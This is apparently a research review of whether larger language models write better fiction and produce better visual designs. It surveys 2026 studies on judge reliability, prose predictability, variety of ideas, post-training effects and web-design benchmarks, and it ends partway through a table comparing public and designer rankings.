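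Even these experts often disagreed. Their agreement on quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 for excerpts from models given only a prompt. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If each option wins half the time, a kappa of 0.41 means that two experts agree on about 70% of pairs. The general readers' kappa was 0.08, or about 54% agreement on the same assumption. The two groups also tended to have opposite preferences on quality, so the choice of judges can decide which text wins.

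Agreement varies widely between panels. *RAVEL* (2026) hired 36 people with writing expertise, whose agreement reached a kappa of 0.71, at a cost of $10 for each set of nine scores. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites a study in which experts' agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 across tests of creativity in stories. Judges probably agree more when the texts differ more in quality or the question is more specific. A low kappa may therefore mean that the texts are close in quality, not that the experts lack skill.

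### Model judges

A model judge is much cheaper than a panel and can grade thousands of texts quickly. It usually works from a scoring guide. *LLM Review* (2026), for example, used GPT-4o to score science-fiction stories from 0 to 5 on five aspects, including character depth and world-building, and averaged the scores from three runs.

Model judges do well on concrete questions. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared a model judge with people on questions such as a story's genre, its tone and whether it was complete. The judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time.

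AI judges do worse on overall quality. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best off-the-shelf judge agreed with people's preferences 73% of the time, and judges trained on such preferences reached 78%. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 models averaged only 53.9% on subjective writing preferences, barely better than chance. A small study of 30 blinded pairs, *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), found 63.3% agreement on which text followed the instructions better but 40.0% on creative quality, where ties were allowed and kappa was only 0.08. Yet the judge was fairly consistent with itself, giving the same verdict on creative quality 83.3% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the texts.

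Human disagreement limits how well any judge can do. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58%. The sample is small and the reports were not fiction, but a judge that disagrees with a person is not necessarily mistaken.

A more serious problem for measuring growth is that a judge can give every model the top score. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected blind ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by five AI models. Human raters gave the two groups almost the same average for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5, so its scores could not show whether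 any of the five models was more creative than another.

Model judges can also heavily favour AI text. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a model judge gave them an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. On the usual scale, that gap means odds of about 280,000 to 1 that the judge would prefer the GPT-5.2 review. Using more judges does not necessarily help. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in AI answers, pooled eight model judges by majority vote, and they still did worse than one small judge trained on human preferences.

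Post-training may cause this bias by making a model both write more predictably and rate predictable writing more highly. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two open model families of 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had versions from each stage of training write short stories and judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

Training made the stories more predictable, by 7% to 9% per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr, as measured by how surprising a model from the other family found them. But it barely changed the judges' choices of the better story. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by even one percentage point, though the data are consistent with a rise of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

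Training made other biases worse. When asked which story was more creative, trained judges gave more weight to length, and by the final stage they also gave more weight to which story came first. One Zephyr judge chose a story with its words scrambled over the intact version 87% of the time when asked which was more "creative", but chose the intact version 88% of the time when asked which was "better". Most of the other trained judges simply favoured one position when asked about creativity.

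The study covers only small models and ten writing prompts. Because each pair mixed stories from different training stages, it also cannot fully separate a preference for predictable stories from one for stories by more heavily trained models. When Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make less predictable stories with a single model, several stopped making sense, so a judge might have been right to mark them down.

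A better scoring guide may not be enough, because some qualities are hard for a model to put into words. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), one model labeled texts by a criterion and another tried to work out the criterion from the labels. This worked for local features, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, but worked poorly for qualities such as comic voice. The trend across models suggested that greater capability would not fix this. Yet people had moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that seemed to have such a limit.

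### Formulas for novelty and variety

Automatic measures need no judge and cost almost nothing. Some count how often a text repeats words or grammatical patterns, and others measure how far its phrases differ from existing writing. Tutone and colleagues compared seven such measures with their human ratings, and most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording is not found on the web, correlated at 0.07 with rated creativity.

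Models can also be given creativity tests from psychology. One of these, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers based on how people use it, and the score is the average distance between all pairs of words. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) gave this and similar tests to 55 models and compared the results with three rankings of creative writing. It then repeated the comparison after adjusting for each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

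| Creative-writing ranking | Judged by | Correlation with the noun test | After removing general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | The public | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| EQ-Bench | Claude Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Mazur | Several model judges | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The noun test was the best predictor of creative writing, and the only test that was statistically significant throughout the table. But model judges produced two of the three rankings, so those correlations partly reflect agreement between automatic measures. The correlation with public votes is the weakest, and accounts for about a quarter of the variation between models.

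It is also easy to score well on the test without being creative. A simple program that picks distant words scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. GPT-5.4, the top-scoring model, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. No test in the study predicted how much a model's answers to a repeated request would vary.

Scores in Chatbot Arena's public creative-writing ranking have a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU-Pro scores. A larger model could rise in that ranking by understanding requests better and making fewer mistakes, with no separate gain in literary ability.

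### First impressions and what they can catch

Readers who know that a text comes from a very large model, as Fable 5's early users did, may look harder for depth, take an odd phrase as daring instead of clumsy, and remember the best answers. A high price or a famous developer can also raise readers' expectations, and loyalty to an older model can lower them.

Within hours of GPT-5's release in August 2025, users complained that it was colder and less creative than GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought the older model back a day after retiring it. An anonymous developer then built a site where people could compare answers from the two models without knowing which was which. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5.

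That contrast does not prove that expectation alone caused the complaints. People chose whether to post their results, and the developer had told both models to give short, unformatted answers so that nobody could recognise them. This may have removed some of the warmth that users missed. OpenAI had also deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering, so its personality really had changed. To measure the effect of a name, researchers would need to show the same texts to different readers with true labels, false labels or none. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether their readers would have the same preferences if they knew that a text came from AI.

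Early reviewers can still notice things that benchmarks miss. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, most of them technical users, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They said benchmarks failed to capture how well a model fits a person's work and style, how it handles ambiguous requests and how stable its answers are. In a separate experiment on coding problems, the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit different kinds of user and had AI models compare the answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original prompts, 6% on prompts rewritten without personalisation and 77% on personalised prompts.

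Long projects can reveal other abilities. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends studying a few long, messy tasks closely. In the first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention. Such trials can give early warning of a new ability, but a few cases cannot show how fast it grows. If reviewers report that a large model handles a whole novel or website better, researchers can check that impression with a blind test.

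### A fair test of size

To isolate the effect of size, a developer would train at least four models that differ only in size, for instance with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters. All would have the same architecture, training text and post-training, and none would be trained on another's outputs. Because larger models can make good use of more text, the developer could also train a second series in which size and training text increase together, to show what developers gain in practice.

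Researchers would publish the prompts, the rules for choosing judges and the planned analysis before generating any answers. The prompts would include long projects as well as short pieces. Every model would have the same word limit and thinking budget and give one answer to each prompt, so nobody could pick the best of several.

Professional editors and designers would then compare the results in pairs, with identities hidden and the order shuffled. Designers would use each web page, not just look at a picture of it. Several experts would judge every pair, as would a separate group of ordinary users, since they may disagree with the experts.

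Comparing four model sizes with one another takes six pairings. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that a win rate based on about 260 direct votes has a typical error of 3 percentage points. All six pairings would need 1,560 votes, which would cost $11,700 at the $7.50 per comparison that Chakrabarty's experts earned. In practice the test would need more votes, because votes by the same expert or on the same prompt are not independent. Even so, judging would cost very little compared with training the models.

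The last stage is to fit a curve to the ratings against the logarithm of model size. The table shows how three rules would divide a total gain of 300 Elo points among the steps. The exponential rule assumes a doubling with every 100 billion parameters.

| Increase in parameters | Logarithmic | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 billion | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 100 | 27 | 0 |
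| 100 to 1,000 billion | 100 | 270 | 300 |

An error of 3 percentage points equals about 21 Elo points when two models are evenly matched. The test could therefore easily distinguish a logarithmic rise from a linear or exponential one, but distinguishing those two from each other would be hard. Adding models with 300 and 600 billion parameters would help.

The ratings would still show only how reliably judges prefer a larger model. To measure the improvement in a real unit, the editors and designers could also record how many minutes they need to make each piece publishable. If that time halved with every additional 100 billion parameters, the improvement would be exponential in the strict sense.

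## Has prose improved with model size?

Larger models are usually more competent writers, though there are exceptions. Their prose tends to be more coherent and controlled, and to fit the request better. Originality is fairly separate from competence, and includes surprise, variety from one piece to the next and a distinct voice. There is much less evidence that it improves with size. The way a developer trains a model can affect its prose more than its size does.

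None of this evidence can establish exponential growth. Most of the studies compare only two to four sizes of a model, and many use scores with a fixed maximum.

### Competence

The most direct approach is to give models of different sizes the same writing assignments. *LLM Review* used 100 prompts for science-fiction stories of about 300 words and had GPT-4o score the stories out of 5 on five aspects. The table shows the average of those five scores. The last column measures novelty by how far the stories' sentences are in meaning from the closest passages in about 1,000 classic science-fiction books.

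| Model | Judge's average score | Distance from classic science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3.73 | 0.449 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.00 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 3.37 | 0.329 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 3.78 | 0.386 |
| GPT-4o | 4.13 | 0.388 |

In both families, the larger model got the higher score. Novelty stayed level in Llama. The results for Qwen were mixed, since the larger model's sentences were further from the classics in meaning but its vocabulary was closer to theirs. The researchers conclude that size mainly improves writing quality. But the four open models are tiny by current standards, and GPT-4o may have favoured its own stories.

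How the models worked together mattered as much as their size. The scores above come from a review process in which three copies of a model each wrote a draft, criticised the others' drafts and then revised their own without seeing the other revisions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama writing alone averaged 3.54, less than the 1-billion-parameter version using this process. The process takes about nine times as much computation as writing a story once.

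*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks, including writing a New Yorker-style story of at least 2,000 words. Models too large to run on ordinary research hardware, such as those in the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, led open models with under 80 billion parameters by about 15% in creative writing. The two groups also differ in training data and methods, so size may explain only part of the lead.

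Larger models sometimes score worse. In *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues asked models for stories and used a model to score the stories out of 100 for usefulness, originality and surprise. Usefulness here means coherence, logic and fit to the prompt, so it is close to competence.

| Model | Usefulness | Originality | Surprise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
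| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 52.7 | 53.4 | 39.9 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 55.1 | 61.9 | 40.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 48.6 | 63.4 | 34.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 44.7 | 66.2 | 31.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 66.8 | 71.0 | 57.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 85.5 | 90.7 | 77.6 | 84.6 |

In Qwen2.5, the average score peaked at 14 billion parameters. Above that size, usefulness and surprise fell while originality kept rising, nearly the reverse of what *LLM Review* found. He and colleagues suggest there may be a best size for creativity. The Qwen3 results make that unlikely as a general rule, because the 235-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion one by about 20 points on every measure. The four Qwen2.5 averages are also within 5 points of each other, and model judges are unreliable on creative quality, so the peak may be noise or a result of how Alibaba trained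 each size.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, averaged 77.9, compared with 48.8 for Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size but answers directly. That 29-point gap is much bigger than the gain from making Qwen3 almost 30 times as large. Planning a plot before writing it may help a model keep a story coherent, although a judge may also prefer the style of reasoning models.

Very small models may be unable to finish a story at all. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, gave models the first and last sentences of a story and asked them to write what came between. A panel of AI judges then assessed coherence, realism and whether the plot reached its ending. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.03 out of 1, GPT-4o 0.33, and Qwen3-32B 0.38 without thinking and 0.48 with it. The rise from 0.03 to 0.33 is weak evidence of explosive improvement,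 because the models come from different families and the first score is close to the test's floor.

### Competence compared with professional writers

A model can outperform a smaller one more easily than it can match a professional writer. In the preregistered study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, trained writers and leading AI models imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors. At first, the models had only a prompt, and expert readers strongly preferred the human excerpts. The models' odds ratios were 0.13 for writing quality and 0.16 for faithfulness to the author's style, where 1 would mean no preference. General readers, however, tended to prefer the models' excerpts on quality.

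The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on each author's complete works. The experts reversed their verdict and now favoured the model, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for style. General readers also preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpts.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters without adding any, so the model was already large enough to avoid what the experts had disliked, at least in short excerpts. The result is less informative about originality, because the assignment was to imitate an existing voice. A model that writes a convincing page in a famous novelist's style may still be unable to invent its own style or sustain one through a novel.

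### Measuring how predictable a model's prose is

Readers often complain that AI fiction is trite. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) measured this. Sui gave a model the beginning of a professionally written story and had it write the next sentence, at the same length as the author's. The same model then calculated how surprising each of the two sentences was. Sui repeated this throughout each story, for about 9,000 sentences from the New Yorker and 23,000 from workshop stories by skilled writers. The study covered 28 models, including different versions of the same model.

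A token's surprisal is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. The loss in scaling laws is the average surprisal over a text. A token given a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, one given 10% has 2.3 and one given 1% has 4.6. Sui divided the average surprisal of the author's sentence by that of the model's sentence. A ratio of 2 would mean that the author's sentence had twice the average surprisal.

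The table gives the ratios for the New Yorker stories. A base model is one that has had pretraining but no post-training.

| Family | Parameters | Base model | After post-training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% |
| | 13 billion | 2.19 | 2.48 | 13% |
| | 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 2.20 | 3.30 | 50% |
| | 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.99 | 39% |
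| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% |
| | 12 billion | 2.15 | 3.29 | 53% |
| | 27 billion | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% |

Size made almost no difference to the base models. The ratio changed by at most 0.13 between the smallest and largest in each family, and in Gemma it rose. Post-training widened the gap between author and model in all three families, but by less in the larger models. In Gemma, increasing size beyond 12 billion parameters did not reduce this widening further.

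A model does not have to be large to avoid this effect. Post-training slightly lowered the ratio in both Llama 3.1 8B (from 2.17 to 2.13) and Mistral Small 24B (from 2.12 to 2.07). Sui concludes that developers can avoid the added predictability by choosing their methods well.

The ratio can fall without larger models writing less predictably, because they predict all text better, including the author's. Sui also reports how unpredictable each post-trained model's sentences were to the model itself. In OLMo 2, this measure rose from 0.91 at 7 billion parameters to 0.97 at 32 billion, so the larger model's sentences were a little less predictable. But it fell from 0.91 to 0.88 in OLMo 3, and from 0.76 to 0.74 between the smallest and largest Gemma. In those two families, the ratio fell because the larger model predicted the human author's text better.

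### When a model scores its own writing

A model chooses words to which it assigns high probability, so its own sentences will usually have low surprisal. Suppose *P* is the model's probability distribution over possible sentences and *Q* is the author's. The model's average surprisal on its own writing is H(*P*), the entropy of its distribution. Its average surprisal on the author's writing is H(*Q*) + KL(*Q*‖*P*). The KL term measures how much the two distributions differ and is never negative. Even if the two entropies were equal, the author's writing would therefore have higher average surprisal whenever the distributions differed.

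To check how much this mattered, Sui had a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, score sentences by four post-trained models. The ratios fell from 2–4 to 1.02–1.16. The authors' sentences were still more surprising, but most of the original gap came from the models' familiarity with their own writing.

This check included the 4-billion and 12-billion versions of Gemma, whose original ratios had been 3.90 and 3.29. The larger model's apparent advantage disappeared when Llama was used to measure how surprising their sentences were on the New Yorker stories, with an average of 2.74 for each. This casts doubt on the idea that post-training harms the prose of larger models less, though one pair of models can't settle the matter.

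Sui relies more on a second measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which shows how closely a sentence follows from the story so far. For each token, it compares the probability given the story so far with the probability given only the earlier words of the same sentence. If the story raises a token's probability from 5% to 20%, the token contributes ln 4, or about 1.4. A high average means the sentence is largely what a reader of the story would expect.

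By this measure, too, all four models were more predictable than the New Yorker authors. When Llama did the scoring, the authors' sentences averaged 1.31 and the models' averaged between 1.73 and 1.93. These gaps are about a fifth to a third as large as when the models scored themselves. Among base models, the self-scored gap was 8% to 14% smaller for the largest model in each family than for the smallest, so size may help slightly.

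The gap in PMI was about 25% wider for creative writing than for news or student essays. This supports the complaint about fiction in particular, since a story is freer to take an unexpected turn than a news report, which has to follow from the facts.

Unpredictable prose isn't necessarily good, since a random string of words would be very surprising. Sui compared surprisal with the scores of a model trained on experts' preferences and found average correlations of only 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for AI text, which account for about 1% of the variation in scores or less. Making a model less predictable would therefore do little by itself to improve these scores.

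### Variety of ideas

Predictable wording and a narrow range of ideas are different faults. To measure the range of ideas, Tan and colleagues had a model write ten possible next steps and grouped those that meant the same thing. They then calculated the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of probability in each group. If all ten steps mean the same thing, H is 0. If all ten differ and are equally likely, H is ln 10, or 2.30. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of different ideas. The table shows results for a test of inventive problem-solving with everyday objects.

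| Model | Semantic entropy | Effective number of ideas | Task score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.13 | 8.4 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Nemotron version) | 2.19 | 8.9 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.08 | 8.0 | 0.51 |

Larger models were better at solving the problem, but the ideas they considered were no more varied. Tan and colleagues call these abilities convergent and divergent creativity, and conclude that only convergent creativity grows with model size. They suggest that training rewards correct answers more than exploration.

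That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the smallest model already had more than eight different ideas out of a possible ten, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better. In the one test that involved stories, Tan and colleagues compared only Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and the two modes of Qwen3-32B. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, the smallest of these, was the least competent and the least varied, with an effective 6.6 ideas, compared with about 8.8 or 8.9 for the others.

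Hou and colleagues found a similar split with different tasks. The largest models were not significantly better at divergent thinking, which the study tested with prompts such as listing creative uses for a bottle or imagining what would happen if people could no longer sleep. Models that scored well on novelty did not reliably score well on quality or variety, and sometimes did worse. A single "creativity" score can therefore rise because a model becomes more competent, even if its ideas are no more original.

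### Combining ideas and breaking habits

The psychologist and philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished creativity that combines familiar ideas from creativity that explores the possibilities within a set of rules. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds in computer programming. Combination problems required a model to combine techniques from different fields. Exploration problems banned the usual solution and then each new solution the model produced, so it had to keep finding new approaches. The score multiplied correctness by novelty, so a novel program that didn't work scored zero.

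Increasing model size improved combination substantially but exploration much less. Across six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, programs became more correct while their novelty fell or levelled off. Wang and colleagues call this "convergence-by-scaling". They think larger models learn common patterns more thoroughly and so are less likely to depart from them.

The pattern may not hold across different model families. On combination problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was correct about four times as often as Qwen2.5-7B, and its programs were slightly more novel. Its lead in both was larger on exploration problems. Google has not published the model's size, so the comparison can't show an effect of size, but it shows that one model can be more correct than another without being less original.

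It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to prose. Fiction seems to involve the same two kinds of creativity, since a novelist may combine a ghost story with a courtroom drama or do without a narrator that readers expect. But an unusual novel can succeed with one reader and fail with another, unlike a program that follows an unusual method, which either works or doesn't.

### Models are becoming more alike

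A model might be original on its own and still write much like its competitors. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave the models ten requests for unusual uses of common objects and 100 open-ended requests from real users. They then measured how far apart in meaning the answers were between different developers' models released at around the same time.

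Answers became more alike on both sets of requests. The average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the real requests. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, choosing a different model to represent each developer, and the trend was downward every time.

This is a trend over time, and the study did not separate out the effect of size. Developers increasingly train on similar text with similar methods, and some train their models on other models' outputs, any of which could make models more alike without a change in size. The study also collected only one answer from each model per request. For the unusual uses, it compared whole lists, so similar layouts may have made the answers look closer in meaning than they were. Even so, the growing similarity should concern anyone who hopes for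 fresh ideas from each new generation of models, especially on a task that asks for unusual ones.

### How post-training can narrow a model's style

When developers use reinforcement learning, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result is then:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose a model can open a story in three ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and raters slightly prefer openings that feel familiar. If the reward is β times the logarithm of the old probability, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The new probabilities are 78%, 20% and 2%. After a second round of the same training, they are 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%, so the model has almost stopped using the unusual opening even though the raters never objected to it.

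Sui suggests that something like this happens in practice, because the reward models that stand in for human raters tend to favour confident, clear and typical answers. Sui also blames the penalty, but under the formula a stronger penalty keeps the new model closer to the original, so the penalty alone should preserve whatever variety the original had.

Other evidence supports the broader claim that post-training makes prose more predictable. In Sui's data, post-training lowered the surprisal that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assigned to its own sentences by 18%. Nik Khah and Bahreini used a different model to do the scoring and found a drop of 7% to 9% for OLMo 2. Their task was different, but the comparison suggests that the effect is real and that self-scoring exaggerates it.

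Reasoning training has mixed effects. Models with this training scored much higher with He and colleagues' judge, but in Sui's study every reasoning model that had a matching base model was more predictable than its base. For OLMo 3 7B, the ratio was 2.20 for the base model, 2.74 for the reasoning version and 3.30 for the version that answers directly. A reasoning model may plan a better story than a base model but tell it in more predictable words.

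### Ways to restore variety

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model pick unlikely words more often, but this does not help much. When Sui raised it from 1.0 to 1.5 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the gap in surprisal between the authors and the model narrowed by only about 8%. *LLM Review* found that higher temperatures can also make a story less logical.

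Better instructions can also improve a model's writing. He and colleagues explicitly asked for creativity in their prompts, and every model they tested this way scored higher for storytelling. Fine-tuning on an author's books can change the style far more, as Chakrabarty's experts found, but it only replaces the model's usual voice with that author's.

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, tried to make answers more varied without training the writing model. They argue that rewarding a creative answer makes the model repeat it, so it stops being creative. They therefore trained a separate model to write a short note suggesting how to approach each request. The writing model reads the note before answering. The note earns a high reward only if the answers it leads to are good, different from the usual ones and different from each other.

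The researchers generated 64 answers to each request and counted those that were novel, of high quality and distinct in meaning. Their method averaged 22.8 such answers, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that train the writing model directly. They had trained the note-writer to help Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its notes increased the number of distinct answers from four commercial models by 4.5 to 10 times, and quality rose slightly.

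This suggests that large models can produce far more varied answers than they usually do. A short note multiplied the variety several times over, so variety does not depend on size alone. However, the test covers many kinds of open-ended request, and automatic systems scored the answers, so it is not yet known whether professional readers would find stories written this way more original.

### Complaints and praise in 2026

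Sam Altman has acknowledged that a newer model can write worse than an older one. At a town hall in January 2026, he admitted that OpenAI had got the writing wrong in GPT-5.2. He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and he hoped later versions would write better than GPT-4.5, its very large 2025 model.

People who believe that size matters for prose could see this as support, but Altman attributed it to OpenAI's priorities, and the company has not published the size of either model. His admission shows that gains in reasoning do not automatically carry over to writing, but not how well GPT-5.2 would have written if OpenAI had given prose more attention.

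Early opinions of Claude Fable 5 were divided, and they fit the distinction between competence and originality. Mollick was impressed by its long rhyming poem, which requires a great deal of control, but he still found the model's style weird. Cherny praised its taste.

A blind comparison of Fable with Opus 5 would be more informative, because Opus 5 scores about the same on general benchmarks and may be smaller. If professional editors consistently preferred Fable's fiction, that would be some evidence that size improves fiction in ways those benchmarks don't measure, though a difference in training could also explain the preference.

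## Has creative design improved with model size?

Language models have become much better at design since 2025, but no published study measures how much of the improvement comes from size. The closest thing to a test compares two open models from one family, and the larger one did clearly better.

Design here means visual work that a language model produces by writing code or files: web pages and app interfaces, drawings, documents and slides, games and 3D scenes. It excludes pictures from image generators, which are a different kind of model. A design has to both work and look good, and it can do one without the other. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, notes that a page can render without errors and still look anything from poor to excellent.

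### From code to picture

A language model designs by writing text that another program turns into something visible. A browser renders a web page from HTML code. Drawings often use SVG, a format that lists shapes and their coordinates, and 3D scenes use scripts for modelling software. If the model accepts images, it can then compare a screenshot with the request, edit the code and render it again.

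Tom's Hardware's *Open-source tool designs LEGO builds with more than 2,000 real pieces* describes a tool in which an AI agent writes a plan and then a Python program that places the bricks. The agent inspects a rendered image and adjusts the program until it considers the design complete. Claude Opus 5.5 used the tool to design a garden of 2,175 pieces, but nobody has built it, and the tool doesn't check whether a structure would stand up. The tool's developer finds that only the leading AI models can manage large, accurate builds. Those models are probably large, but they also have better training and think for longer.

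Size is most likely to help with writing the code, since the model must know many techniques and keep a long program consistent. Inspecting the result depends on vision, which was still a weakness in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* judged that neither company's models were very good at it. Tools can partly make up for weak vision. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find items in screenshots. In the scores Mowshowitz lists, Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 5 points without tools but by only about 1 point when both could run Python code.

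More time to think and revise can improve a model's designs without any change in its size. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by blind public votes on the web pages they build. In mid-November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1715 at its "high" thinking setting and 1772 at the next setting up, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site. The 57-point gap means the longer-thinking version should win about 58% of votes against the other.

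*The Single-File Test* (2026) tested four families of models on building a web page in one attempt and found that longer reasoning did not improve quality overall. But it compared different companies' chat services, not one model at several settings, and the models could not revise their pages.

### Two sizes of the same model

*WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 101 requests to build complete websites with several pages. GPT-4o scored screenshots of the sites out of 5 for appearance and fit to the request. An automated agent then clicked buttons and submitted forms to check whether each site worked.

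| Model | Parameters | Appearance | Sites that load | Sites that pass the functional checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 2.57 | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 3.39 | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 3.14 | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 3.67 | 42.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5 | Unpublished | 3.34 | 90.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7 billion | 2.73 | 30.6% | 1.6% |
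| WebGen-R1 | 7 billion | 3.94 | 95.9% | 29.2% |

The two Qwen3 models are the closest to a controlled comparison. With four times the parameters, the larger model produced five times as many working sites, and its pages looked better. Most of the gain in working sites came from the larger model making fewer errors that stop a site from loading. Of the sites that loaded, about 30% of the smaller model's and 31% of the larger model's passed the functional checks. Two sizes are not enough to show whether the growth is linear, exponential or neither.

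Jiang and colleagues think that appearance improves more easily with size than function does. Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher than GPT-5 for appearance, but produced fewer than half as many working sites. But total size alone is a poor guide. A Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion total parameters, only 3 billion of them active, scored 2.60 for appearance, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter model.

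The last two rows of the table show what training can do without any increase in size. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 600 websites written by GPT-4.1, then gave it 400 steps of reinforcement learning. A site that failed to build received no points. Otherwise, GPT-4o awarded up to 5 points based on screenshots, and there were small bonuses for running without errors and for planning in the required format. The resulting model, WebGen-R1, learned from these visual judgments but writes a whole site in one pass without looking at it.

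WebGen-R1 got the highest appearance score of any model tested and produced nearly as many working sites as DeepSeek-R1, which is almost 100 times as large. Its appearance score is probably too high, because GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing. However, three experienced developers also rated 101 generated sites, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with GPT-4o's, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from the model learning GPT-4o's preferences.

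### What the public and designers prefer

The top score on Arena's web-development ranking has risen steadily. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) put it at 1511 on 9 January 2026. Arena (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 1654 on 19 June, and IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) showed Fable 5.2 leading with 1822 in the last week of November. The score rose by about 27 points a month from January to June and 31 a month from June to November. As with any such rating, the points are not units of quality, but if Arena kept its scale fixed, the November leader would beat the January leader in about 86% of votes.

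In Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), 68 professional designers cast 4,311 blind votes across 33 design briefs, most of them adapted from real commissions. The table compares the two rankings in November. Points are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Public votes (Arena) | Designers' votes (Contra Labs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 1822 | 1713 |
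| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | 1820 | 1691 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 1773 | 1667 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $10 | 1769 | 1366 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | 1764 | 1638 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $10 | 1745 | 1668 |

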